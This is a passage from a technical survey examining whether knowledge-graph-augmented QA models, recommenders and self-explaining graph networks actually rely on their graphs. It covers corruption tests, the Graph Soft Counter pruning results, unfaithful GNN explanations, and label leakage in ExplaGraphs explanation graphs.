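In a separate study, Raman and colleagues asked people to judge the paths that MHGRN's attention ranked highest. For each benchmark, they sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and took the top path for every answer option from both the original graph and the RL-RR graph. Three people rated each path for readability (whether it makes sense) and usability (whether it is relevant to the question and answer). A majority vote settled each rating, and the average ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.

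| Rating | Paths from original graph | Paths from RL-RR graph |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, CommonsenseQA | 0.360 | 0.353 |
| Readability, OpenBookQA | 0.357 | 0.199 |
| Usability, CommonsenseQA | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Usability, OpenBookQA | 0.111 | 0.100 |

The raters gave paths from the original graph very low usability scores. On CommonsenseQA, they found paths from the corrupted graph slightly more usable than the original ones. In one question, James wants more personal cards and chooses not to print them. The original path links "print" and "handwritten" as antonyms, which is a sensible reason to answer "handwritten". The corrupted path replaces that relation with NotDesires, and the raters gave it zero on both scales.

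These ratings have two weaknesses. Agreement between the raters was only slight (Fleiss' kappa was 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters also judged a path for every option, so on CommonsenseQA four paths in five led to wrong answers, and good reasons for wrong answers are hard to find. The usability of paths to the right answer may therefore have been considerably higher than 0.08. Even so, the ratings help correct the impression left by the few attractive examples in papers that introduce such systems.

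The ratings are direct evidence that the paths are not very plausible explanations. Raman and colleagues also take the ratings as a sign that people and classifiers process the graph differently, because MHGRN "successfully utilizes" paths that people struggle to use. But they know only that MHGRN answered correctly and gave these paths the most attention, and the answer may have come from the text. The evidence about faithfulness comes from the accuracy tests.

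### Other explanations for the accuracy results

Raman and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that such models "do not use KG info in a way that makes sense to humans". They are more cautious in the paper, where they leave open how the models process the graph. This caution is justified because accuracy on a corrupted graph can stay high or fall for several reasons.

RL-RR's reward includes the classifier's accuracy, so the program that relabels the edges may write useful signals into the graph. Suppose a classifier has learned to favour answers that an IsA edge connects to the question. The program could put IsA on the edge from "produce" to "market" and Antonym on edges that lead to wrong answers. Produce is not a type of market, but the classifier would now choose "market" more often. The program can do this only to a limited extent because all the questions share one graph,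 and a label that helps one question may harm another. Even so, a classifier's staying accurate under RL-RR doesn't show that it ignores its graph. A classifier that ignored the relations would score the same under RL-RR as under simple replacement, and on CommonsenseQA the scores differ by about two to three points.

The RL-RR result still counts against reading the subgraph as an explanation. If the classifier works well with (produce, IsA, market), it is responding to the label in a way that has little to do with what IsA means to a person. The edge influences the prediction, but a person reading the subgraph would be misled about how the classifier uses that edge.

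Raman and colleagues mention a more charitable possibility, that some of ConceptNet's relations are doubtful and an alteration will sometimes correct one by accident. This could explain why a model occasionally does slightly better with an altered graph than with the original, but it is unlikely to explain why a classifier does equally well with ten edges.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so RN's score of 66.8% means 334 right answers. If the deletion made 20 of those wrong and 20 of the others right, the score would stay the same, but the changes would matter to someone trying to explain one of those 40 answers. A stronger test would count how many answers change and measure how far the probabilities move. The later tests that delete parts of the graph for one question at a time come closer to this.

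The opposite problem arises when accuracy falls, because the drop overstates how much a system relies on the graph's facts. The classifiers never saw a corrupted graph in training, so a strange input may disrupt them regardless of how useful the missing facts were. Losing useful facts should at most return a system to the level it would reach without them. Yet after deletion, MHGRN scores 51.0% on CommonsenseQA, below the text-only model, and RippleNet falls to 45.98% on Last.FM, worse than guessing. The CommonsenseQA results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that the systems actually use those facts.

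Alterations that preserve more of the graph's structure would reduce this problem. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), which studies knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, includes a shuffle that repeatedly swaps the tails of two randomly chosen edges. Every node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, and every relation stays with its head, so only the pairing of heads and tails changes. If performance falls after such a shuffle, a change in the number of connections per node can't be the reason.

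*The Mechanism Matters* also points out that real errors probably come in clusters, as when a graph lacks every edge of one type or every fact about one entity. Random corruption imitates these errors poorly, so a classifier that tolerates scattered errors could still fail badly on all questions about one subject.

### Training on corrupted graphs

Tests on a frozen classifier can't show whether it needed true facts during training. Other researchers have trained systems on corrupted knowledge from the start, which also makes the altered input familiar to the system.

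*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) covers language models that take in outside knowledge, including KnowBERT and LUKE. The experiments replaced the knowledge matched to each text with random knowledge, in both training and testing. Across 12 datasets, the matched knowledge worked no better than the random knowledge. The paper suggests that models may treat the added knowledge much like white noise. This result goes further than the frozen-classifier test, because the matched facts were apparently unnecessary in training as well as in testing. It applies to knowledge-enhanced classifiers only by analogy, though, because not all of these models retrieve a subgraph for each question.

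Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, extended the recommender experiments to ten systems and four datasets. Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the first item the user likes. In one test, they replaced the knowledge graph with a graph of which users had interacted with which items, which gave the systems no new information. Eight of the ten systems then did better on a dataset of Amazon book reviews.

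Zhang and colleagues also replaced the head, relation and tail of randomly chosen facts, in steps up to 100% of the graph. Only one system, KGIN, got steadily worse on all four datasets as the share of false facts rose. The others stayed between 87% and 102% of their original scores. With every fact false, the score of one of them, KTUP, fell by 0.3% on average.

There were exceptions, however. On the film dataset MovieLens-1M, a system called KGRec scored 0.672 with the original graph and 0.363 when each item connected only to itself. KGRec and RippleNet, which both use attention to filter facts, used their graphs most consistently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this filtering may be why. If they are right, attention may be more informative in these systems than in those where the graph adds almost nothing. A corruption test could then show which systems are worth explaining through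 their graphs.

*GreaseLM* (2022), which introduced a successor to QA-GNN, contains a result that seems to contradict the noise baselines. GreaseLM passes information back and forth between the language model and the graph network in several layers, instead of combining their outputs at the end. Initializing its nodes with random vectors lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA development questions from 78.5% to 60.8%. Using vectors that the TransE method learns from a graph's triples lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

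The loss of almost 18 points shows that the node vectors strongly influence GreaseLM's answers. But 60.8% is also well below the 68.7% that Yasunaga and colleagues measured for RoBERTa-large alone (though on different questions). The random vectors probably interfered with how the model processed the text. The experiment did not change the edges, so it is not evidence that GreaseLM uses the facts that connect the nodes. Repeating Raman and colleagues' tests on GreaseLM or QA-GNN, with every edge altered and the weights frozen, would be more informative.

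### Altered graphs in the prompts of large language models

Large language models receive triples as text, so a false triple becomes a false sentence in their input. Sui, He and colleagues (2024) applied the four simple alterations to such input in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* Their questions need paragraph-long answers, such as a comparison of two historical events. The facts come from DBpedia, a graph based on Wikipedia. They measured factual accuracy with FActScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports.

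GPT-4o scored 55.3% with no outside knowledge. With the original graph, it scored 72.5% when given retrieved triples and 75.3% when given subgraphs. Scores fell as corruption increased, but they fell less with connected subgraphs than with triples or paths. Once Sui and colleagues had altered about half the edges, models given triples or paths did worse than models that reasoned step by step without a graph.

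This is quite unlike the OpenBookQA result, and it suggests that the content of the triples affects what a large language model writes. The tasks may explain some of the difference. A long answer contains many claims, and the model can copy a false triple into any of them. A multiple-choice question requires only one decision, which the model may already be able to make from the text alone. Sui and colleagues report averages, so we can't tell from their results which triple led to a particular claim.

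In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024), replacing random nodes in the subgraph harmed answers more than deleting them did. This also suggests that the models used the graph as more than a hint about the topic, because wrong nodes should otherwise do little more harm than missing ones. The harm was greater for ChatGPT, the strongest model tested, than for the smaller Vicuna models. For the classifiers on CommonsenseQA, however, deletion did slightly more damage than false relations or wrong tails.

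*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, the KAPING paper, compares retrieved triples with random ones about the same entities. The random triples are true and on topic, so the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing the right facts. Using a graph with false triples would instead test whether the model can be misled.

Some newer results are closer to those of the older classifiers. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) describes a test on medical questions that used an automatically extracted graph. Removing the rarest kinds of triples, 40% of the total, raised accuracy slightly, from 64.85% to 65.28%. Many facts in such a graph evidently make no difference to most answers, even though a retriever could select them and a display could present them as reasons.

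*The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) compares real and shuffled graphs as aids for generating scientific hypotheses, using five scores for the output. For Llama-3.1-70B, none of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral-7B scored significantly better with the shuffled graph on all five. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the real graph was clearly better on one score and slightly but significantly worse on another. Unlike FActScore, scores for hypotheses do not necessarily penalize false statements, so a shuffled graph might even help by suggesting unusual combinations. How much a large language model depends on the truth of its subgraph therefore seems to vary with the model and the task. A developer who wants to present the subgraph as an explanation would have to run the test on that particular system.

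## What graph encoders compute: evidence from pruning and edge counting

Corrupting a graph can show that a classifier's answers depend on it, but not what the graph encoder computes from it. Yasunaga and colleagues suggested that QA-GNN could be viewed as "executing soft queries" on the knowledge graph. A database query might retrieve the presidents of European countries that have never held the World Cup, and the network would do something similar for a question in ordinary language. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, examined KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN and concluded instead that such encoders may do little more than count edges.

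### Pruning as a diagnostic tool

Pruning removes weights from a neural network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Wang and colleagues pruned a graph encoder to find out which of its parts are unnecessary. They used sparse variational dropout, a compression method from *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov, 2017). The method adds random noise to every weight during training and learns how much noise each one can have without harming the predictions.

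Each weight has an average value $\theta$ and a noise level $\alpha$. At every training step, the program draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and uses the weight

$$w = \theta\,(1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon).$$

Training adjusts both $\theta$ and $\alpha$ to make predictions accurate while reducing a penalty that shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. Noise in an important weight causes errors, which keeps its $\alpha$ low, but the $\alpha$ of an unimportant weight climbs because nothing offsets the penalty. An $\alpha$ of 19 corresponds to switching the weight off 95% of the time. At very high noise levels, $\theta$ itself shrinks towards zero, and the program deletes the weight. With this method, Molchanov and colleagues cut the number of parameters in one family of small image classifiers by a factor of up to 280, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

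Wang and colleagues applied the method to the three graph encoders and recorded the share of weights left in each layer. Pruning did not lower accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test split. KagNet's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.5%, MHGRN's from 71.1% to 72.7% and QA-GNN's from 73.4% to 73.6%.

In all three systems, pruning removed nearly all of the layer that processes the initial node embeddings, the vectors that give concepts such as "produce" and "piano" different starting values. QA-GNN also did not need its relevance scores. But its edge encoder, which processes each edge's relation and the types of its two end nodes, kept a large share of its weights.

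QA-GNN computes its raw attention scores with query and key layers. Pruning also removed most of the weights in these layers, especially in the first three of the five graph layers. If it had removed all of them, every node would have given its neighbours equal weight, and displaying the attention would have been pointless. QA-GNN can evidently reach its usual accuracy with very little learned attention.

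### The Graph Soft Counter

Wang and colleagues then built an encoder from little more than the parts that had resisted pruning. Their Graph Soft Counter (GSC) gives each edge a single number between 0 and 1, called its soft count. A small two-layer network computes this number from the relation and the types of the two end nodes (context, question, answer or other). As in QA-GNN, the context node has a link to every question and answer concept. The names of the concepts play no part in the calculation, which runs as follows:

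1. Set the value of every node to zero.
2. Add to each edge's number the value of the node where the edge starts.
3. Replace each node's value with the sum of the numbers on the edges that end there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once.
5. Take the context node's value as the graph score, and add it to a score from the text encoder.

Only the network that produces the soft counts has learned weights. The steps after that are plain addition.

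This example uses the merchant question with the candidate "market" and a hypothetical graph with the five edges below. The soft counts are invented, and the example omits the reversed copy of each edge that the real program adds.

| Edge | Soft count | Number in second round |
|---|---|---|
| produce → context | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.0 = 0.1 |
| store → context | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| market → context | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
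| produce → market (AtLocation) | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.0 = 0.5 |
| market → store (IsA) | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |

After the first round, "market" has a value of 0.5 from the AtLocation edge, "store" has 0.3 from the IsA edge, and "produce" has 0 because no edge ends there. In the second round, the program adds each node's value to the edges that leave it. Three edges end at the context node, so the graph score is $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.2$.

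The five soft counts also add up to 1.2. With two rounds and a graph of only question and answer concepts, the results always match, because each edge's soft count reaches the context node exactly once. If $n_t$ is the number of edges of type $t$ and $s_t$ is the soft count for that type, then

$$\text{graph score} = \sum_t n_t\, s_t.$$

Suppose the rival answer "office" has only the edges that link it to the context node. Its graph score is $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4$. If the text encoder scores "office" at 2.5 and "market" at 2.0, the totals are 2.9 for "office" and 3.2 for "market", so the graph changes the answer from "office" to "market".

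### Accuracy with about 3,000 parameters

All the systems in the table use RoBERTa-large as their text encoder. The CommonsenseQA results are for the in-house test split, which researchers use because the official test answers are secret. For the last two rows, Wang and colleagues replaced the soft counter with a plain count of how often each edge type occurs and used a small network to turn the counts into a score.

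| Graph encoder | Learned parameters | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.01 | – |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |
| Plain count, single edges | – | 73.62 | – |
| Plain count, up to two steps | – | 74.13 | – |

It is safer to call GSC and QA-GNN equally accurate than to call GSC better. On the official CommonsenseQA test, GSC scored 76.2% and QA-GNN 76.1%. On OpenBookQA, the comparison depends on which QA-GNN score is used. The QA-GNN paper reported 70.53%, but Wang and colleagues found that this figure came from the version of the model that did best on the test questions. Choosing the version on the development questions instead gave 67.80%, with runs ranging from 64.8% to 70.2%. With AristoRoBERTa, a text encoder that also receives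 written science facts, GSC's lead was clearer, at 86.67% to 82.77%. Wang and colleagues also report in their conference slides that the counter beat other graph networks on MetaQA, a set of questions about films.

GSC did best when its graph contained only concepts from the question and the answer. With other nodes added, up to a limit of 256, it scored between 72.8% and 74.4%. So it gains nothing from an intermediate concept such as "food" linking "produce" and "market", although such concepts make a displayed path look like a line of reasoning.

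Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Great Truths are Always Simple*, reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up study of QA-GNN. They tested the graph encoder without the text encoder and found that its accuracy held up even when they compressed each node embedding to a single number. Deleting a considerable share of the links, however, lowered accuracy substantially. They then built their own counter, SAFE, which counts types of path instead of types of edge. If $f_p$ is the number of paths of type $p$ and $x_p$ is a learned value for that type, SAFE computes

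$$x = \sum_p x_p f_p$$

and rescales the result before adding the text encoder's score. It has 4,700 parameters and scored 74.03% on CommonsenseQA and 69.20% on OpenBookQA.

Jiang and colleagues also tested each half of QA-GNN alone. The graph encoder correctly answered at most 60% of the CommonsenseQA development questions, while the text encoder correctly answered at least 70%.

### What a trace of the counter contains

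GSC comes close to the interpretability that supporters of these systems promised, because anyone can trace its graph score back to individual edges. It also adds the text and graph scores together, so a user can see how much of an answer's lead came from the graph, which an attention display doesn't show, although the text score remains unexplained.

The trace only counts edge types, though, and a reader who sees (produce, AtLocation, market) will think the meanings of "produce" and "market" affected the score. In the example, the edge adds 0.5 because it is an AtLocation edge from a question concept to an answer concept. An AtLocation edge from "merchant" to "office" would also add 0.5 to the score for "office". An accurate explanation would be "one AtLocation edge and one IsA edge between question and answer concepts".

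The trained soft counts are also less intuitive than the invented ones. In Wang and colleagues' list of the thirty edge types with the highest values, the top nine all connect one question concept to another, led by the reversed form of Desires at 0.96. They explain that edges with higher counts contribute more to the graph score. But all candidate answers share the same question, so these edges normally add the same amount to every candidate's score and can't affect the choice. Training therefore does little to correct their values.

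The highest value for an edge between an answer concept and a question concept is 0.31, for the relation "is". AtLocation edges between question and answer concepts are not on the list, so their value must be below 0.04. The triple that most people would pick as the best reason for "market" would therefore barely change the score.

SAFE's values make more sense to a person. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, paths with relations such as Causes and CapableOf get high values, and paths with the vague RelatedTo get low ones. Each path type has a fixed value, so a table can list every value before the system processes any question.

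### Whether the larger encoders also count

The accuracy results show that counting is enough for these benchmarks, but they don't prove that QA-GNN or MHGRN counts, since two programs can reach the same score in different ways. As further evidence, Wang and colleagues compared which questions each system answered correctly. The correct answers from one run of GSC overlapped most with those from a second run, followed by QA-GNN, MHGRN and RoBERTa alone. But this is also the order of their accuracy, and more accurate systems tend to share more correct answers whatever they compute.

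Even two runs of GSC were both right on only 69% of the questions, although each run got about 74% right. Retraining the same model therefore changed the result on roughly one question in ten, which makes small differences in overlap hard to interpret.

The pruning evidence has a similar gap, because sparse variational dropout pushes the network to discard whatever it can during training and produces a new set of weights. The pruned QA-GNN shows that the task doesn't require node embeddings, but the original may still have used them. KagNet and MHGRN each gained about 1.5 points from pruning, so the pruned versions don't behave exactly like the originals.

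The larger encoders may also be able to do more than these benchmarks require. Yasunaga and colleagues report that QA-GNN did much better than a language model alone at answering logical queries on a knowledge graph. But they didn't compare it with an edge-counting model, so we can't tell from this result whether it was doing anything more complicated than counting.

A small encoder may be easier to train. When Jiang and colleagues used only a tenth of the CommonsenseQA training questions, SAFE scored 56.5%, RoBERTa alone 42.8% and QA-GNN 37.8%. With so little data, QA-GNN's graph encoder made the system worse. Ease of training could also explain some of GSC's success, and that part would then be weak evidence of what QA-GNN computes when it works well.

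Edge counting would explain why relabelling the edges removed MHGRN's advantage on CommonsenseQA, since relabelling changes the counts, but it doesn't explain why MHGRN stayed accurate on OpenBookQA after Raman and colleagues had deleted nearly every edge. A more direct test would keep every edge type in QA-GNN's subgraphs but swap the concepts' vectors, so that "produce" had the vector for "piano". If the encoder only counts edges, its answers should stay the same.

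Even if the encoder ignores the identity of concepts, they still affect the system as a whole because the retrieval program matches them by name. Deleting (produce, AtLocation, market) from ConceptNet would change the edge count, so a particular fact can influence an edge-counting model's answer even though the encoder has no access to what the fact is about.

### Graph networks that select their own explanations

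GSC is easy to trace because it is so small. Other researchers have tried to make full-sized graph networks explain themselves. In their designs, an extractor $e$ selects part of the input graph $G$, and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from that part alone:

$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that the selected part of the graph can be a completely unfaithful explanation, even though there is no text encoder that could determine the answer separately.

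Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains two irrelevant nodes, one green and one violet. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to recognize the selected node's colour. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation is a single green or violet node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five well-known designs can reach the best possible training score in this way.

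They also deliberately trained three network designs on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, and in 11 of the 12 cases the networks' explanations closely matched the ones they had been trained to give. Similar failures arose in ordinary training, with settings that encouraged small explanations. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, SMGNN reached 86.8% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. GSAT highlighted the digits on the same task, and SMGNN picked out emotional words when it classified short texts, so faithfulness varied with the combination of network and data. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) had already found in preliminary tests that faithfulness depended heavily on the dataset.

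Common tests of faithfulness often miss these failures. On the coloured graphs with planted explanations, a test that deletes random edges outside the explanation rejected between 0% and 11% of them. Azzolin and colleagues' own test, EST, keeps the explanation $R$ and adds back different parts of the graph, looking for the largest change in the prediction:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big),$$

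where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. It rejected 48% to 49% of the same explanations, and more when it tried more combinations. It can also reject faithful explanations, because a partial graph may confuse the network simply by being unusual.

The retrieval programs of KagNet and QA-GNN are separate from the answering model, so they can't learn to encode its answer in the nodes they select. A system that trains its retriever and answering model together might learn to select the node "food" whenever it favours "market", and a person would find the selection reasonable.

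Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, tested whether a network gives the same explanation when it receives its own explanation as input. Often it doesn't. On graphs with known correct explanations, the scores of important edges stayed stable, while those of some unimportant edges changed. Tai and colleagues attribute the changes to message passing, since lowering the weight of one edge alters the information that reaches its neighbours. They correct an edge's score $m$ by reducing it in proportion to its change $\Delta s$ between the two passes:

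$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\, (1 - \eta\,\Delta s)\,m\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. This consistently improved the explanations and added only about 4% to 6% to the computing time. But stability is not proof of faithfulness. If the extractor in the coloured-graph example receives the green node alone, it finds no red or blue nodes, treats this as a tie and selects the green node again.

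Even a faithful extractor may reveal little about the rule behind a prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under ideal conditions, popular self-explainable GNNs select the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the full graph. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has any edge, and another whether every node has one. If a graph passes both checks, the smallest subgraph is a single edge for either classifier, so a user can't tell from the explanation which rule the classifier follows.

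According to the same analysis, these explanations work well for tasks where the label depends on whether a particular pattern is present. The smallest subgraph then contains the pattern, and adding more of the graph can't change the prediction. This would be true of a question that one connecting fact settles, but not of one that depends on comparing edge counts between competing answers, because no single path shows why one total is higher.

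## Explanation graphs written by people, and whether models reason through them

The systems described so far select their explanations from an existing graph, and the paths they select often differ from the reasons a person would give. Some researchers have instead asked people to write their reasons as small graphs, and have trained models to write similar ones. These models can either choose an answer and then write a graph to explain it, or write the graph first and use it to choose the answer.

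### How people wrote the graphs

*EXPLAGRAPHS* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 3,166 pairs of short texts on 71 debate topics. Each pair consists of a belief and an argument that either supports or counters it. An explanation graph of three to eight triples connects the argument to the belief. To avoid easy examples, annotators wrote about two thirds of the pairs with a language model predicting the argument's stance. If the prediction was correct, the annotator had to rewrite the pair, up to a limit of three or four attempts.

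In one pair, the belief is "Cosmetic surgery should be banned" and the argument is "Cosmetic surgery is not worth the risk", so the stance is "support". Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023), in *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, reproduce the gold graph for this pair, meaning the human-written graph that serves as a reference. Here each triple is followed by its probable meaning:

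- (cosmetic surgery, is a, risky): the surgery carries risks
- (risky, used for, human body): those risks affect the patient's body
- (human body, has property, precious): the body is valuable
- (precious, desires, banned): a threat to something valuable calls for a ban
- (banned, used for, risk): bans are a way of dealing with risks

Together, the triples suggest that the surgery endangers something precious and so should be banned. But several make little sense alone and would not belong in ConceptNet. Saha and colleagues accept that some triples are not facts and have to be read in context. "Human body" and "precious" appear in neither text, and 79% of the graphs include at least one such concept.

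The annotator who wrote a graph knew the belief, the argument and the stance. The relations came from a list of 28 adapted from ConceptNet, and the list includes a negated version of each relation, such as "not desires". Three other people then saw only the belief and the graph, and chose "support", "counter" or "incorrect". The graph passed if the majority choice matched the original stance. Otherwise, another annotator, who knew the stance and the checkers' verdict, repaired it by adding, removing or replacing triples. The share of correct graphs was 67% at the first check, 81% after one round of repairs and 90% after two.

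*COPA-SSE* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2022) collected 9,747 explanations for 1,500 questions that ask for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Workers saw both options with the correct one marked, and wrote triples that linked concepts in their own words using ConceptNet relations. For "The flashlight was dead" and the effect "I replaced the batteries", a highly rated explanation is that flashlights use batteries, batteries create power and replacing them restores it. Most explanations (61%) are a single statement.

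Five other workers rated each COPA-SSE explanation from one to five stars. After a second round of writing, 98% of the questions had at least one explanation with 3.5 stars or more. The raters knew the right answer, so the stars measure plausibility, not whether someone could work out the answer from the explanation, as the ExplaGraphs checkers had to do.

### Measures of an explanation graph

Saha and colleagues defined several measures for graphs that models write, and later work on ExplaGraphs uses the same ones.

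| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Stance accuracy | Share of pairs for which the model chooses the right stance |
| Structural correctness | Share of pairs with the right stance and a valid graph (connected, without cycles, with at least three triples and at least two concepts from each text) |
| Semantic correctness | Share of pairs that pass the structural test and whose graph leads a separate classifier to the right stance when it reads only the belief and the graph |
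| Graph edit distance | Number of additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the graph into the gold graph, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst score |
| Edge importance | Share of edges whose removal lowers a separate classifier's confidence in the right stance |

The classifier for semantic correctness is a version of RoBERTa trained on human-checked graphs and deliberately corrupted ones. Its labels matched human judgments on 68% of the model-written graphs, so its scores are only a rough measure of correctness.

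Edge importance sounds like a measure of faithfulness. For a belief $b$, an argument $a$, the right stance $s$ and a graph $G$ with a set of edges $E$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\mathbf{1}\big[\,p(s\mid b,a,G\setminus e) < p(s\mid b,a,G)\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if removing edge $e$ lowers the probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise. But the probability comes from a classifier trained for this measurement, not from the model that made the prediction. The measure therefore shows whether an edge is useful to another model.

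An edge counts as important if removing it lowers confidence at all, so about half of all edges would count if removal moved confidence up or down at random. Gold graphs score 46.8%, or about 51% of the edges in the graphs that passed the earlier tests. The same calculation gives between 42% and 54% for the five systems that Saha and colleagues built. These scores are so close to chance that they are weak evidence of which edges matter.

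### Choosing the stance before or after the graph

In the stance-first systems, RoBERTa predicts the stance from the belief and the argument. A second language model, BART or T5, then generates a graph from both texts and the predicted stance. In the graph-first systems, the graph generator receives only the two texts, and RoBERTa then predicts the stance from the texts and the graph. One graph-first system uses a structured generator instead of BART or T5. It selects concepts, predicts the relation between each pair, and then solves an optimization problem that forces the graph to be connected and free of cycles.

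The table gives results in per cent for the 400 test pairs, half of which have the stance "support". In the last row, RoBERTa receives the gold graph.

| Order | Source of graph | Stance accuracy | Structurally correct | Semantically correct (classifier) | Semantically correct (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance first | BART | 87.2 | 25.7 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Stance first | T5 | 87.2 | 38.7 | 19.0 | 10.5 |
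| Graph first | BART | 68.5 | 18.7 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Graph first | T5 | 69.0 | 32.5 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| Graph first | Structured generator | 72.5 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| Graph supplied | People | 91.0 | 91.0 | 83.5 | 80.3 |

A stance-first graph can't have caused the prediction, because RoBERTa predicted the stance before the graph existed. The generator receives the label but not the computation that produced it. If RoBERTa predicts the wrong stance, the generator will try to justify it. The graph may still mention considerations that influenced RoBERTa, since both models receive the same texts, but nothing in the design ensures this. The same concern applies to large language models that cite evidence after reaching an answer.

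In the graph-first systems, the graph does influence the answer. If RoBERTa had ignored it, accuracy should have stayed near 87.2%, but it fell by 15 to 19 points, or 59 to 75 fewer right answers. Saha and colleagues also found that these graphs made the classifier less confident. The more accurate systems did not use their graphs to make predictions.

The stance-first graphs score slightly better mostly because a graph counts as structurally correct only if the stance is right, and the stance-first systems get more stances right. Among pairs with the right stance, 44% of T5's graphs were valid when the stance came first and 47% when the graph came first. For BART, the figures were 29% and 27%. Giving the generator the stance therefore did little to help it produce valid graphs.

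The size of the drop in accuracy probably depends on which graphs the classifier was trained on. If it was trained on gold graphs, which nearly always indicate the right stance, it would have learned to rely on them, and a bad graph at test time would mislead it. Its 91.0% accuracy with gold graphs fits this account, since it is close to the 90% of graphs from which human checkers could infer the right stance. A classifier trained on flawed graphs might have learned to give them less weight, and the accuracy of the graph-first systems might then have stayed closer to 87.2%.

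### Label leakage in gold graphs

With gold graphs, the classifier got about 15 more test pairs right than it did from the texts alone. But gold graphs reveal the label by design. The people who wrote and repaired them knew the stance, and a graph passed only if checkers could infer that stance without seeing the argument. The gain therefore doesn't show that a good graph helps a model to reason.

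The semantic correctness scores show that a model can recover the stance from the belief and the graph, without the argument. The classifier for this measure predicted the right stance for 83.5% of the gold graphs. Only 91.0% of the pairs reached this stage, so the classifier was right on about 92% of those it received.

Saha and colleagues did try to exclude the most obvious giveaways. They required graphs to be "non-trivial", so an annotator could not explain the belief "Factory farming should be banned" with (factory farming, desires, banned). They also checked whether some relations were more common with one stance, and found that negated and non-negated relations had broadly similar frequencies in "support" and "counter" graphs. Looking only for "not" in the relations should therefore be of little help in predicting the stance.

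A model can still infer the stance by comparing the relation with the belief. In the cosmetic surgery example, the belief is that something *should be* banned, and the graph contains (precious, desires, banned). In another pair, the belief is that factory farming *should not be* banned, the argument is that it feeds millions, and the graph contains (necessary, not desires, banned). Both arguments support their beliefs, although only one of the relations is negated. A model could predict both stances correctly by checking whether the belief and the triple agree about banning, without using any information about surgery or farming.

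Two examples can't show how often this shortcut works, and comparing relation frequencies would not detect it. Changing "desires" to "not desires" in the cosmetic surgery graph, while leaving both texts unchanged, would show whether the classifier relies on that one triple. If its answer switched to "counter", the other four triples would have had little influence on the decision.

Leakage is acceptable if the graphs are meant to explain the right answer to a person, since a complete explanation should enable a reader to reach the conclusion. But it makes gold graphs a poor test of whether a model can reason from a graph, because someone who knew the answer has already done the reasoning. A system in use would have to write or retrieve its graph without help from someone who knows the answer. Gold graphs can also serve as a standard for judging retrieved subgraphs, which doesn't require a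 model to predict the stance from them.

### Better graphs with almost the same answers

Most later work on generating these graphs still predicts the stance first. *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) kept the original stance classifier and improved the graph generator with contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell good graphs from corrupted ones. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) also took the stance from the original classifier, but had a model write the graphs as Python code. Cui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Graph Generation via Generative Pre-training over Synthetic Graphs*, first trained BART on about 300,000 artificial examples made from ConceptNet. Their method, EG³P, also generates the graph after the stance.

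Han and colleagues trained a single model, FLAN-T5, to write the stance followed by the graph. They then used reinforcement learning to reward graphs that resembled the gold ones. They also tested GPT-4 with two or six worked examples in the prompt and no training on the task. The results below are percentages for the 398 development pairs.

| System | Stance accuracy | Structurally correct | Semantically correct |
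|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 86.2 | 46.5 | 31.6 |
| T5-Large with contrastive learning | 86.2 | 52.7 | 37.9 |
| BART-Large with EG³P | 88.2 | 49.0 | 37.4 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 91.7 | 47.0 | 35.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL with reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 61.8 | 48.5 |
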